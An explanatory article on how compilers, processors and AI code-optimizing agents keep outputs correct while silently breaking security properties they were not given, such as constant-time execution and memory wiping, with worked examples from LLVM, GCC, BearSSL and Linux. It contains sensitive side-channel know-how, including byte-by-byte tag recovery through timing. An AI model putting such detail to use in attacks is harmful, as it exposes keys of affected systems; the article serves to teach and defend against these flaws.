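# How optimizers, from compilers to AI agents, silently break security properties missing from their objective

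## What does it mean for an optimizer to break a property it was never given?

In computing, an optimizer is anything that rewrites a program to improve a score such as its speed or size. The most familiar optimizers are compilers, which translate the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Processors also optimize, by reordering and predicting work while a program runs. AI agents built on large language models are the newest kind of optimizer. A developer gives the agent a code base and a slow task, and the agent edits the code until the task runs faster. The optimized program must still do what the old one did, which in practice means producing the same outputs. But security often depends on things that outputs do not show, such as how long a program takes or whether a password stays in memory afterwards. An optimizer can therefore destroy a security property while every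 output stays correct.

### Two ways to compare a tag

Suppose a server has to reject forged messages. The sender and server share a secret key. The sender uses the key to compute a short value from each message, called an authentication tag, and attaches it. The server recomputes the tag from the message and its own copy of the key, and accepts the message only if the two tags match. Tags are commonly 16 bytes (128 bits) long, which allows 2¹²⁸ different tags, far too many for a forger to try.

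A protected comparison goes through all 16 bytes whatever it finds on the way:

```
diff = 0
for i = 0 to 15:
    diff = diff OR (received[i] XOR correct[i])
if diff = 0: accept, else: reject
```

XOR gives zero for two equal bytes and something else for unequal ones. OR lets any difference pile up in `diff`, which ends at zero only if all 16 pairs match. The more obvious way to write the comparison stops at the first mismatch:

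```
for i = 0 to 15:
    if received[i] ≠ correct[i]: reject and stop
accept
```

On a wrong tag this does far less work. It always compares the first byte. It reaches the second only if the first happened to match, which for a random guess has a probability of 1/256, and the third with a probability of 1/256². The average number of bytes compared is therefore

1 + 1/256 + 1/256² + … ≈ 256/255 ≈ 1.004

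against 16 for the protected version. Both versions return the same verdict for every possible pair of tags, so a test suite that checks verdicts will pass both, however many pairs it tries. If the rule is to keep the fastest version that passes, and the timing workload consists of wrong tags, the early exit wins.

The faster version rejects a guess with a wrong first byte after one comparison, and a guess whose first five bytes are correct after six or more, so its running time reveals how much of the guess was right. An attacker who can measure the difference can work out the tag one byte at a time. BBB, in *HMAC verification with EVP Interface*, a post to a mailing list for users of the cryptographic library OpenSSL, describes the effort as linear in the length of the tag, which for a 16-byte tag and perfect measurements means at most 256 guesses per byte, or 4,096 in all. The post explains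 that the timing reveals a secret even though tags are sent in the open, because the attacker doesn't otherwise know the correct tag for their own message. For this reason Nir and Langley (2018), in *ChaCha20 & Poly1305*, the specification of a pair of encryption and authentication algorithms, require a comparison protected against this leak and rule out "optimized but insecure library functions" such as `memcmp`, the C language's standard function for comparing memory.

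Byte counts are only a rough guide to time. In *crypto*, a patch that carried a protected comparison into an older version of the Linux kernel, Yonan (2016) reports that an ordinary comparison of 512 bytes takes about 50 processor cycles when the contents differ and up to about 850 when they match. For 16 bytes the gap is much smaller, so the early exit may save very little, and Yonan's protected version for that length needs no loop on a 64-bit machine, just two 8-byte XORs joined by an OR. The early exit can also leak less than the textbook account suggests. MITRE's *CVE-2025-40204* (2025), a public record of this mistake in the kernel's code for the network protocol SCTP, describes differences of nanoseconds that an attacker would have to extract statistically from network jitter. It adds that on some 64-bit machines the ordinary routine compares 8 bytes at a time. A forger would then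 have to get all 8 bytes right before the timing changed, which means searching 2⁶⁴ possibilities instead of the textbook's 256.

The mistake is still common. In March 2026, *net/tcp-md5* (Biggers, 2026) replaced `memcmp` with the protected routine in three places where Linux checks 16-byte tags on TCP connections, a feature used mainly to protect sessions between the internet's core routers. OSV's *CVE-2026-43383* (2026) lists versions as far back as Linux 2.6.20, released in 2007, as affected. It rates the flaw as critical and easy to exploit, whereas the SCTP record rates exploitation as hard, for stated reasons that seem to apply to both flaws. In both cases, programmers called a routine that others had tuned for speed, even though speed was the wrong goal there; no optimizer removed a protection. The TCP code still accepted and rejected tags correctly for about nineteen years, and nothing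 in its behaviour gave anyone reason to look for a flaw.

### The terms

An optimizer's *objective* consists of the score it optimizes and the checks its result must pass. In the example, the score is the time per comparison and the checks are on the verdicts. *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark for language models that optimize code, uses the same type of objective. A model's patch must apply to the code base, preserve its function, and improve running time or memory use by more than the measurement noise.

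*Functional correctness* means giving the right output for every input, and both comparisons have it. A *non-functional property* concerns how a program runs, such as its timing, its memory use, or what it leaves behind when it finishes. An objective can include some non-functional properties, such as speed, but problems come from the ones it leaves out. An *unstated requirement* is a property that people rely on but that appears in neither the objective nor the checks. "Unstated" here means not stated to the optimizer. Even if the programmer of the protected comparison explained its purpose in a code comment, the requirement is still unstated for a compiler, which discards comments before optimizing the code.

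An optimizer breaks such a property *silently* when losing the property causes no error, failed test or warning. A program that gives a wrong answer in some rare case may go unnoticed for years, but it isn't silent in this sense, because a test of that case would expose it. Testing outputs can't expose the early exit, because every output is correct.

### Timing attacks and constant-time code

A *side channel* is a route by which secrets leak through the effects of running a program, such as the time it takes or the memory it touches. The study of timing as a side channel goes back to 1996, when the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* that the running time of common encryption software could reveal entire secret keys. Kocher points out that people would intuitively expect a much smaller leak, perhaps the number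 of ones in the key.

These systems raise a number to a secret power. A simple program for this reads the secret exponent bit by bit, multiplying when the bit is 1 and skipping the multiplication when it is 0. The time a multiplication takes also varies slightly with the numbers involved. An attacker who already has the first few bits can work out, for each of many messages, how long the next multiplication would take if it happened. If the measured total times rise and fall with those predictions, the bit is probably 1. Kocher tested this attack on a widely available toolkit running on a 120-MHz PC. With 250 timings, he could tell the right guess for a pair of bits from a wrong one in 88.5% of trials. After a wrong guess, every later prediction stops matching the timings, so the attacker can go back and correct it.

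The obvious defence against timing attacks is to make every operation take the same time, but Kocher explained why this is difficult. His list of things that cause unexpected timing variation starts with compiler optimizations and also includes memory caches and instruction timings. Fixed-time code is also slow, because every operation has to take as long as the slowest case, and optimizers are designed to remove that extra time.

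Programmers call the usual defence *constant-time code*. The name is inexact, as Pornin concedes in *Constant-Time Code* (2025). The running time may vary, as long as nobody can infer anything about a secret from timing measurements, even statistically. For example, the time taken by OpenSSL's protected comparison depends on the length of the data but not on the contents, according to OpenSSL's *CRYPTO_memcmp* (2019). In practice, programmers try to achieve this by following three rules.

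1. No branch may depend on a secret. Two paths through a program seldom take equally long, and the choice of path leaves traces in the processor's caches.
2. No memory address may depend on a secret. Data already in a cache arrives sooner than data from main memory, so access times reveal which addresses the program has used before.
3. No instruction whose duration varies with its inputs may work on a secret. Integer division is the usual example.

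Any operation that violates a rule is a *secret-dependent operation*. The early exit violates the first rule because whether the loop stops depends on the correct tag. One of the standard techniques that *Breaking Bad* (Schneider, Lain and colleagues, 2024) describes is removing early exits from loops. Another is replacing a choice with arithmetic. To return x or y depending on a secret bit, a program can turn the bit into a mask of all ones or all zeros, combine x with the mask and y with the inverted mask, and join the two results. The same instructions run whatever the bit is.

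A program can follow the rules and still be unsafe on some machines, and not every violation helps an attacker. Schneider and colleagues note that some secret-dependent operations leak a whole key, some a single bit, and some perhaps nothing exploitable. The rules ban them all because attacks improve. Another weakness is that programmers mostly apply the rules to source code, while processors run the machine code compiled from it.

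### What a compiler does to a program

D'Silva, Payer and Song describe the stages of compilation in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*. The compiler first breaks the source text into tokens and arranges them in a tree that represents the program's grammatical structure, rejecting programs with syntax errors. It then checks that the program follows the language's rules on types and declarations. Next, it translates the program into an *intermediate representation* (IR), an internal form with a small set of instructions that does not depend on the target processor. Most optimization happens on the IR, in a series of steps called *passes*. One pass may delete code that can never run, while another may move a calculation out of a loop so that it runs once instead of on every iteration. Each pass can make further optimizations possible in other passes. Finally, the compiler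 turns the IR into machine code, often with more optimizations specific to the processor.

A compiler's optimizations must preserve the program's meaning as the language standard defines it. D'Silva and colleagues observe that standards often leave out running time, power consumption and memory use, so a compiler can change them without violating the standard. They use the term *correctness-security gap* for cases where such a change makes a program insecure.

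The tag comparison shows how little protection the source code offers. Yonan warns in the patch that "a smart compiler" might detect that the program only uses the result as a yes or no, and put the early exit back. To prevent this, Yonan placed the function in its own file and compiled it at a setting with fewer optimizations. In *crypto*, a proposed change to the same function, Barros (2013) called this defence fragile because a later compiler might add a new optimization at that setting. Pornin gives an example of a recent compiler undoing a masking protection, and insists that this is "not a compiler defect", because finding such shortcuts is a compiler's job.

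### What an AI agent does to a program

An AI agent speeds up a program by trial and measurement. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical loop. A profiler, which records where a program spends its time, runs on the slow task, and the agent receives a summary of the results. The agent edits the code and submits a patch. A controller program applies the patch, rebuilds the software and runs the tests that the change affects. If any test fails, the agent receives the error messages. If all pass, the controller measures the speedup, profiles the new version and starts another attempt. After at most five attempts, it keeps the fastest patch that passed. In one run, on a text-replacement function in the numerical library NumPy, the controller kept the fourth attempt, which was 5.87 times as fast as the original, over the fifth, which was 5.85 times as fast. With GPT-5.1,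 a model now about a year old, the loop matched the speedups of human experts on 39.2% of the tasks in one benchmark, twice the rate of an ordinary coding agent using the same model.

Deng and colleagues added the test stage because agents left to themselves test too little and "may silently break edge cases". They mean wrong outputs, which better tests can catch. Their controller catches many of these, but it can use only the repository's own tests, which don't check timing unless somebody wrote a test for it.

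Other systems work on many candidates at once. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which maintains a population of programs. A language model modifies some of the better programs, a user-supplied evaluator scores the new versions, and the high scorers are used to generate the next round. The user has to include any property they want preserved in the evaluator or in the model's instructions, and only the evaluator can reject a program.

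Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) have already optimized cryptographic code this way. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, they used AlphaEvolve on software that computes with encrypted data without decrypting it, and within a day made one central operation 2.5 times as fast. Their evaluator tests programs' outputs on random inputs, checks that the encryption parameters remain strong enough, and scores the programs by negative running time. None of the checks they describe tests whether running time depends on a secret. They do name side-channel attacks as a risk of AI-written cryptography, and they chose a program whose data stays encrypted throughout as their first case. A human programmer also reviews the winning program before it enters the library. They would like to reduce that work with an automatic proof that the old and new programs are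 functionally equivalent, which they call an unsolved research problem. Such a proof would be easy to give for the two tag comparisons, so a check that relied on it would accept the version with the early exit.

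## Why can an optimization be proved correct and still destroy a security guarantee?

A proof that two programs are equivalent covers only the effects that the proof treats as observable. For compilers, these are normally a program's inputs and outputs, and an attacker may be able to observe much more. D’Silva and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function that handles a secret key, in outline:

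```
crypt():
    key = read_key()
    ...                  (use the key)
    key = 0              (scrub it from memory)
```

The last line overwrites the key so that nobody can find it later, for example in a memory dump. But `key` is a local variable, which the program can't use once the function returns, so nothing reads the zero. Compiler writers call such an assignment a *dead store*, and a pass called dead store elimination deletes it because it takes time and can't affect the result. GCC, a widely used C compiler, runs this pass by default whenever optimization is on, and researchers have proved the pass correct by several methods. The optimized function computes the same result as before, but it leaves the key in memory.

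D'Silva and colleagues assume a bug-free compiler so they can study how correct optimizations weaken security. They group these effects into three classes.

- **Persistent state.** Secrets stay in memory longer than the programmer intended. Apart from dead store elimination, a common cause is inlining, which replaces a function call with the body of the function. A password that would have lived only as long as a short function now lives as long as its caller. Reordering can also do this. If a program loads a secret only after checking its privileges, a compiler that expects the check to succeed may load the secret first and overwrite it if the check fails.
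- **Undefined behaviour.** The C standard doesn't define the result of some operations, such as adding or multiplying signed integers until they overflow, and compilers may assume that these never happen. If a programmer tests for an overflow after the calculation, the compiler can conclude that the test never succeeds, and delete it.
- **Side channels.** A programmer gives both branches of a decision the same amount of arithmetic so that they take equally long. In one branch, the same calculation appears three times. The compiler does it once and multiplies the result by three, so the branches no longer match.

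The side-channel example shows how an ordinary simplification can remove work that was there only to hide a timing difference. The example is not a strong one, though, because the program branches on a secret key, which breaks the first rule of constant-time code even before it is compiled.

### What a correctness proof leaves out

D'Silva and colleagues describe a correctness proof as a game between a security analyst and a compiler writer. They first fix what an observer can see. The analyst runs the optimized program until something is visible, and the writer has to find a run of the original that looks the same at that point. Play continues from there. If the writer can always answer, the optimized program reveals nothing that the original could not. If the writer can also always answer with the two programs swapped, the programs are observationally equivalent.

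The winner can depend on what the observer can see. Suppose a function computes a + 1 twice, once for a variable x that it never uses and once for its return value. Dead store elimination deletes x. If the observer sees only arguments and return values, the writer wins, because both versions return a + 1. Now suppose the observer can also see what is left on the stack, the area of memory where functions keep their local variables. When a function returns, a real machine usually just moves a pointer and leaves the old contents in place. After a call with a = 5, the original function leaves a 5 and a 6 on the stack, while the optimized one leaves only the 5, so the analyst can point to the difference and win.

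In their talk slides, D'Silva and colleagues explain that correctness proofs miss these attacks because the attacks are impossible on the machine the proofs describe. On that idealized machine, local variables vanish when a function returns, and time, power consumption and caches don't exist.

D'Silva and colleagues propose keeping the proof technique but using a more detailed model of the machine. They suggest one model with a processor's registers and memory, another with caches, and a third that attaches a time stamp to every state. Each proof would then hold for a particular machine and a particular attacker. They only sketch these models, and admit that defining the effect of every C statement on them would be tedious.

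A finer model alone is not enough, because requiring equivalence also rules out harmless changes. In the example with a + 1, the optimized function fails the equivalence test even though it leaves less data behind than the original. On a machine with time stamps, an equivalent program would have to take exactly as long as the original, so no optimization could make it faster. A definition that separates harmful changes from harmless ones has to be stated in terms of secrets.

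### Constant time is a property of pairs of runs

A single run can show that a program gives a wrong answer. It can't show that a program leaks through timing. Suppose the early-exit comparison rejects a forged tag after two bytes. This is informative only because a different correct tag would have led to a rejection after one byte, or three. The definition of constant time therefore compares two runs that have the same public input p but different secrets s and s′:

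for all p, s and s′: leakage(p, s) = leakage(p, s′)

Here leakage(p, s) is everything the attacker can observe while the program runs on p and s. A *leakage model* specifies what the attacker can observe. Under the three rules of constant-time programming, the leakage is the sequence of branches taken, memory addresses used, and inputs to variable-time instructions.

In the tag comparison, p is the forger's tag and s is the correct one. Suppose p begins with the bytes 7 and 1, s begins with 7 and 2, and an alternative correct tag s′ begins with 9. The early-exit loop makes two comparisons if the correct tag is s and one if it is s′, so it violates the definition. The protected loop makes 16 in both cases. Strictly speaking, the definition should only compare secrets that lead to the same verdict, as s and s′ do here, because the verdict depends on the secret and the server reveals it anyway.

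This definition allows optimizations that make a program's leakage quite different, as long as the new program's leakage doesn't vary with the secret.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a general theory of such requirements. It calls the sequence of states in one run a trace, and treats a system as the set T of all its possible traces. An ordinary property is a set P of allowed traces, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces are allowed (T ⊆ P). A *hyperproperty* is a set H of allowed systems, and a system satisfies it if T ∈ H. "In every run, the mean response time is below one second" is an ordinary property. "The mean response time over all runs is below one second" is a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on the others.

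Noninterference, a standard definition of confidentiality, is also a hyperproperty. It requires that secret inputs not affect what an unprivileged user observes. Constant time is noninterference with the leakage included in the observations.

A tester can still check a property of this kind. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if every violation shows up in some fixed number of partial runs, the hyperproperty reduces to an ordinary property of a larger program that runs that many copies of the original side by side (two for constant time).

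### How a legal refinement creates a leak

In its simplest form, as Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation*, explain, compiler correctness means that the compiled program can produce only traces that the source program could also produce. This is a case of *refinement*, in which a new program may narrow the choices that the old one left open but may not do anything else. Ordinary properties survive refinement: if all of a program's traces are allowed, so are all the traces in any subset. Confidentiality may not survive, which Mantel (2001) already described as well known. A two-line program is enough to show why:

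```
h = a secret bit
v = 0 or 1, whichever the implementation prefers
```

The first line of the specification sets a secret h to 0 or 1, and the second sets v to 0 or 1, whatever h is. An attacker who can see v but not h therefore learns nothing about h. But an implementation may replace the second line with `v = h`, because every run of the new program is one that the specification allowed. The attacker can then read h from v. Morgan (2006) calls this the Refinement Paradox in *The Shadow Knows* and proposes a stricter kind of refinement, which forbids any step that reduces the attacker's ignorance.

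C leaves similar choices open. For example, the standard doesn't fix the contents of an uninitialized variable. On a real machine, the variable usually contains whatever was in that memory before, which could be part of a key.

The paradox does not explain why compilers break constant-time code, though. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves some hyperproperties, including those that forbid any two runs from looking different to an attacker who supplied the same public input to both. If no two runs in a set differ in this way, no two runs in a subset can either. Constant time has this form, so refinement would preserve it if the traces included the leakage, but ordinary traces omit it. Abate and colleagues find that a correct compiler preserves noninterference for the events in the source program's traces, but that part of the guarantee is lost when an attacker can observe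 the compiled program in finer detail.

Adding leakage to the traces and requiring the compiled program to reproduce it would again rule out most optimizations. A workable proof has to relate pairs of runs of the compiled program to pairs of runs of the source. Researchers have developed such proofs for the constant-time property.

### Checking for new leaks after the fact

Proving things about a large compiler is hard, so one alternative is to let it optimize freely and check each result. This method, called translation validation, is established for checking correctness. In *Securing A Compiler Transformation*, Deng and Namjoshi (2016) asked whether it could also work for security. They chose a case that looks easy, dead store elimination, and gave the checker the original program, the optimized program, and a list of the deleted assignments.

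Their attacker knows the code, sees the outputs, and can read the program's variables when it finishes, but not the secret inputs. A program leaks if two runs with the same public input and different secrets give different outputs, or if both runs finish but leave different values in those variables. An optimization is secure if every combination of a public input and two secrets that leaks afterwards also leaked before.

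Correctness is easy to check because the checker only has to repeat the analysis that identified the assignments as dead and confirm that the two programs are identical apart from those assignments. This takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's size.

Checking security is impossible in general. The journal version, Deng and Namjoshi (2018), *Securing A Compiler Transformation*, gives a short proof. Take any program Y that has no inputs or outputs. Let h be a secret input and l a variable that the attacker can read at the end. Now compare two programs:

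```
before:   Y;  l = h;  l = 0
after:    Y;  l = h
```

If Y finishes, the first program ends with zero in `l` and the second ends with the secret in `l`, so the deletion creates a leak. If Y runs forever, neither program reaches `l = h`, and nothing leaks. A checker that was always right could therefore tell whether any program Y finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

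For programs with a finite number of states, an algorithm exists, but the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input. All known algorithms for PSPACE-hard problems take exponential time in the worst case. Deng and Namjoshi show that the problem is co-NP-complete even for finite-state programs without loops, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for co-NP-complete problems either.

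A 2016 paper concluded that translation validation for security was "unlikely to be practical". Its theorems support a narrower conclusion, because they rule out only a checker that is always exact, and they concern worst cases. A checker can still be useful if it rejects every change it can't show to be safe, even though it will reject some harmless ones.

The compiler can also make the checker's job easier by outputting a *witness* along with the optimized program, as Namjoshi and Tabajara (2019) propose in *Witnessing Secure Compilation*. For a two-run property, the witness relates pairs of runs of the optimized program to pairs of runs of the original. An independent checker uses an automated logic solver to confirm, step by step, that every leak in the new program matches a leak in the old one, so nobody has to prove the compiler itself correct. The paper gives witnesses for several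 common optimizations.

Namjoshi and Tabajara also explain why requiring secure programs to stay secure isn't enough. Suppose a function wipes a key from memory after use, but stops early if the key is invalid. It already leaks whether the key is valid, so it isn't secure, and the requirement doesn't cover it. A compiler could then delete the wiping and expose the whole key. They instead require each leak in the new program to match a leak in the old one with the same inputs and the same cause.

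Checking code rewritten by AI agents is at least as hard. A checker for arbitrary patches must also handle the deletion of a dead store, which is one of the simplest edits an agent could make, and ordinary patches don't include a witness. For arbitrary rewrites, even functional equivalence is undecidable.

### Building security into the pass

Deng and Namjoshi's own solution was to change dead store elimination so that it can't create a leak of this kind. Their version first works out which variables may depend on a secret at each point in the program. It deletes a dead store only in three situations:

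1. Another assignment to the same variable always follows before the program ends.
2. The variable holds nothing secret just before the store, and nothing secret at the end of the program.
3. The variable holds nothing secret just before the store, every run that finishes passes through the store, and no later assignment to the variable is possible.

None of these applies to the final `key = 0` in `crypt()`, so the algorithm keeps that store. The algorithm can run in polynomial time because it sometimes keeps stores that it could safely delete. For instance, if a program reads a password into the same variable twice and never uses the second copy, the algorithm keeps the second store.

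The guarantee is relative to the original program, whose leaks remain, and it doesn't cover side channels. The same limits apply when other passes are proved secure. Deng and Namjoshi prove that constant folding, which replaces a calculation with its result when the compiler can work it out in advance, is secure against the attacker they model. But in an example from D'Silva and colleagues, the compiler reduces one of two balanced branches to a constant, which makes it easier for an attacker who can time the program to tell the branches apart.

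Modern compilers convert programs to static single assignment (SSA) form, in which each variable has only one assignment. This transformation is insecure even against Deng and Namjoshi's attacker. If a program stores a password in x and later sets x to zero to erase it, the converted program stores the password in x1 and the zero in x2, so the zero no longer overwrites the password. In a follow-up, Deng and Namjoshi (2017) worked on securing this transformation.

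### Is the compiler at fault?

GCC's developers had this argument in November 2002, after a user, Joseph Wagner, complained that the compiler had deleted code that wiped a password using `memset`, C's standard function for filling memory. A maintainer, fw (2002), closed the report, *Optimizer Removes Code Necessary for Security*, as "not a bug in GCC" because under the C standard the call had no externally visible effect. Wagner (2002) disagreed and suggested that the optimizer keep any `memset` that fills memory with zeros, since its purpose is probably security.

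In the same thread, Weimer (2002) replied that a compiler is correct if it follows the C standard and its own documentation, even if it doesn't do what a user expects. Weimer argued that Wagner's rule would fix only one instance of a wider problem. Anyone who needed to scrub memory would still have to inspect the machine code, because C offered no way to tell the compiler that some data was critical and not to copy it. As the SSA example shows, keeping the final assignment of zero doesn't help if the password is in another variable.

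D'Silva and colleagues largely accept this defence and don't call compilers buggy for violating "criteria they were not designed to satisfy". They compare the problem to one that arose when processors began to reorder memory operations in ways that could affect programs running on several processors at once. Compiler writers had designed their optimizations for machines without such reordering, so researchers had to re-examine the optimizations. They developed new tests, and special instructions to keep operations in order where it mattered. D'Silva and colleagues want the same to happen for security.

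The defence settles who is to blame under the standard, but programmers still have a requirement they can't express. They can mark a variable `volatile`, which is meant to make the compiler keep every access to it, but D'Silva and colleagues report that programmers often misuse the keyword and that compilers have implemented it incorrectly. Deng and Namjoshi point out that it also blocks safe deletions, not just dangerous ones.

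Security engineers have spent years disguising their code so that compilers won't optimize its protections away. In *What you get is what you C*, Simon, Chisnall and Anderson call this an arms race and want it to stop, because a compiler upgrade can defeat a disguise without warning. Like Weimer, they observe that C has no way to state a security property, but they conclude that compilers should provide one. C already has keywords that give the compiler extra information so that it can produce faster code. GCC also has options that switch off particular assumptions about undefined behaviour, and the Linux kernel uses several of these options. Simon and colleagues argue that security needs similar controls, and they added two to Clang/LLVM, one for choosing between two values in constant time and one for erasing secrets from registers and the stack.

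## How does a compiler turn constant-time source code into code that leaks?

The compiler usually does this in two steps. One pass identifies arithmetic that chooses between two values, often a *masked select*, in which constant-time code uses a mask instead of a branch. A later pass then implements that choice with a branch. Neither step changes the program's output.

### The masked select

Suppose a program has to return x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0. The masked version is:

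```
mask = −bit
result = (x AND mask) OR (y AND NOT mask)
```

The minus sign is enough to make the mask, because computers represent −1 as a row of ones. With the four-bit numbers x = 1100 and y = 1010, the calculation goes like this:

| | bit = 1 | bit = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| mask | 1111 | 0000 |
| x AND mask | 1100 | 0000 |
| y AND NOT mask | 0000 | 1010 |
| result | 1100 | 1010 |

Sometimes the condition is whether a secret number c is zero. Programmers avoid writing this as a comparison, because a compiler may turn a comparison into a branch. Instead, they combine c and −c with OR. If c isn't zero, either c or −c has its top bit set, so the top bit of the result is 1. For example, if c is 0110, then −c is 1010 and the result is 1110. If c is 0000, so is the result. Programmers then shift the top bit down to the lowest position and make the mask from it.

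The mask has only two possible values, however the programmer makes it. A compiler that can work this out may replace the whole expression with "x if the bit is 1, otherwise y", which is correct for every input but is the conditional the programmer was trying to avoid.

### From a mask to a branch in LLVM

Geimer and Maurice (2025), in *Fun with flags*, traced this process pass by pass in GCC and in LLVM, the framework behind the C compiler Clang. In LLVM, the process begins with InstCombine, a pass that looks for arithmetic it can simplify. When InstCombine finds a masked select, it replaces the mask arithmetic with a single IR instruction, `select`, which returns one of two values depending on a condition.

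The back end, the part of the compiler that produces code for a particular processor, determines how the machine makes the choice in a `select`. On 64-bit Intel and AMD processors (x86-64), it can use a conditional move, or `cmov`, which copies a value into a register only if a condition holds, without a jump. Bernstein (2025), in *The cryptoint library*, notes that Intel lists conditional moves as constant-time. Schneider and colleagues had identified InstCombine as the pass that undoes masks. Geimer and Maurice agree, but they find that this does no harm by itself and that the leak comes from what later passes do with the `select`.

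Their main example is from BearSSL, a cryptographic library. RSA decryption raises a number to a secret power, and BearSSL speeds this up by taking k bits of the exponent at a time and looking up the matching power in a table. Reading only the entry it needs would reveal the secret through the memory address, so BearSSL reads every entry and uses a mask to keep one. In outline:

```
for u = 1 to 2^k − 1:                    (each table entry)
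    mask = −EQ(u, bits)                  (all ones if u = bits, else 0)
    for each word v of the entry:
        t[v] = t[v] OR (mask AND entry[u][v])
```

Here `bits` is the secret index, and `EQ` uses arithmetic to return 1 if its inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The result `t` starts as zeros, so it ends up holding the entry whose number is `bits`.

Geimer and Maurice compiled this code with Clang 18 at `-O3`, a setting that favours speed. InstCombine reduces `EQ` to an ordinary comparison, which the compiler inlines into the outer loop. InstCombine then runs again and turns `mask AND entry[u][v]` into a `select` between `entry[u][v]` and zero. The program still has no secret-dependent branch.

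The next pass that matters is loop unswitching. If a test inside a loop gives the same answer on every iteration, this pass moves the test outside and makes a separate copy of the loop for each answer. LLVM's version does this for `select` instructions as well as for branches. Whether `u` equals `bits` can't change while the inner loop runs, so the pass applies. One copy of the inner loop adds the table entry to `t`. The other only combines `t` with zeros, which has no effect, so later passes delete it. What remains is:

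```
for u = 1 to 2^k − 1:
    if u = bits:
        for each word v of the entry:
            t[v] = t[v] OR entry[u][v]
```

If k is 4, the original code runs the inner loop 15 times. The new code runs it once, or not at all if `bits` is zero. An attacker who can tell when the inner loop runs learns the index, which reveals four bits of the exponent.

Disabling loop unswitching doesn't solve the problem. The `select` then survives until loop vectorization, which speeds up loops by processing several elements with one instruction. This pass creates a version of the inner loop that handles four words at a time and keeps an ordinary version for any words left over. x86 processors have no conditional move for groups of words, so the back end uses a branch in the four-word version. Geimer and Maurice point out that a different vector instruction could have had a similar effect without a branch.

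With vectorization off as well, only the ordinary loop is left, and the back end translates its `select` into a `cmov`. Another pass, cmov conversion, then replaces conditional moves in innermost loops with branches if it estimates that this will save time. It does so here because a branch could let the program skip reading a table entry from memory. The compiled lookup is constant-time only when this pass is off too.

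All three passes can turn the same `select` into a branch, and once one does, the others have nothing left to convert. If a programmer traced the branch to loop unswitching and disabled that pass, another pass would create the branch instead, and the code would still leak.

An optimization can also prevent a leak that another would cause, so disabling it can make the code leak. BearSSL's code for ECDSA, a signature scheme, contains almost the same lookup, and loop unswitching breaks it in the same way. But with unswitching off, the compiler unrolls the inner loop, writing out the iterations one after another, and vectorizes the resulting straight-line code. The back end then turns the `select` instructions back into AND operations with a mask, much as the programmer wrote them. If unrolling is off too, the compiler vectorizes the loop as it did for RSA, and the leaking branch comes back.

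Schneider and colleagues describe other ways for a compiler to introduce a leak. In a BearSSL routine that chooses between two arrays, LLVM 15, when optimizing for size, used a `cmov` to choose an address and then read from that address. The memory accesses revealed the secret even though the code had no secret-dependent branch. In the Botan library, a step in preparing an encryption key XORs a number with a value that is zero whenever a certain secret bit is zero. For RISC-V processors, LLVM 15 added a branch to skip the XOR in that case. Schneider and colleagues call such optimizations misguided because skipping an XOR takes longer than doing it.

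### Why GCC behaves differently

Unlike LLVM, GCC normally represents a conditional move as a branch in its internal form, and a later pass called if-conversion replaces branches with branch-free code where it can. Geimer and Maurice still found that GCC preserved constant-time code more often than LLVM. GCC simplifies arithmetic more cautiously, so it usually leaves masks intact.

In their tests, GCC introduced violations only in code that used the ternary operator, C's shorthand for an if-else that produces a value. GCC treats `c ? a : b` as a branch from the start, and three optimizations can rearrange the branch so that if-conversion can no longer remove it.

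Jump threading merges or removes jumps whose conditions overlap. One test function sets one bit of its result if a secret number is below 10 and another bit if it is above 12. A number below 10 can't be above 12, so after the first test succeeds, the program can jump past the second. GCC could have compiled each test separately without a branch, but the merged version no longer has the form that if-conversion needs. Path splitting applies to loops that contain an if-else, and copies the end of the loop body into both sides to save a jump. The third optimization is loop unswitching, which GCC also has. At `-Os`, the setting for small programs, GCC turns off path splitting and loop unswitching because they can make code longer. Only the jump-threading example still leaked at that setting.

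These examples may not have been constant-time to begin with. Bernstein cites 2011 coding rules for the cryptographic library NaCl, under which programmers had to assume that every comparison in C becomes a branch. The ternary examples already break those rules, and GCC's behaviour mainly shows why the rules exist. The BearSSL lookup is stronger evidence against LLVM, because its source neither branches on a secret nor compares one.

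GCC does sometimes turn plain arithmetic into a comparison, however. In 2021 its developers added an optimization that replaces `(-x)>>31` with `-(x>0)`. For a signed 32-bit number x, both give all ones if x is positive and zero if it isn't, so the arithmetic version is a common way to make a mask. Depending on the surrounding code, the comparison can end up as a branch. Bernstein discovered the change in 2024 while tracing timing leaks in software submitted to a cryptographic competition. (The two expressions can differ for the smallest possible x, where the C standard leaves `-x` undefined. The option `-fwrapv`, which defines it, also blocks this optimization.)

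The developers had justified the change with a single piece of code for 64-bit ARM processors, in which one comparison instruction replaced a negation and a shift. Bernstein argues that it slows down other programs, since mispredicted branches take longer than the arithmetic they replace. He looked at a sample of other optimizations in GCC and Clang and concluded that developers count an optimization as a success if they can find any example it speeds up.

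GCC can also undo a protection without adding a branch. *Efficient and Implementation-Hardened RBLWE on Commodity Cortex-M Microcontrollers* (2026) describes code that splits each secret bit into two random-looking shares. XORing the shares reveals the secret, so the code must never combine them. GCC rearranged one expression so that a single instruction combined them, even though the programmers had marked the function to prevent inlining. The program's output didn't change. The programmers found the problem by inspecting the compiled code, then rewrote the function in assembly.

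### Testing a remedy

A compiled program may leak because of a fault in its source code. To distinguish such faults from those the compiler introduces, Geimer and Maurice compiled the same source with older and newer versions of Clang (12 and 18) and GCC (9 and 13), at both `-O3` and `-Os`. A violation that appears with only one version of a compiler must come from the compiler. They used functions from the BearSSL and MbedTLS libraries. Earlier tests with several detection tools had given them a good idea of which functions were constant-time in the source. They also included a few small examples that compilers were already known to break.

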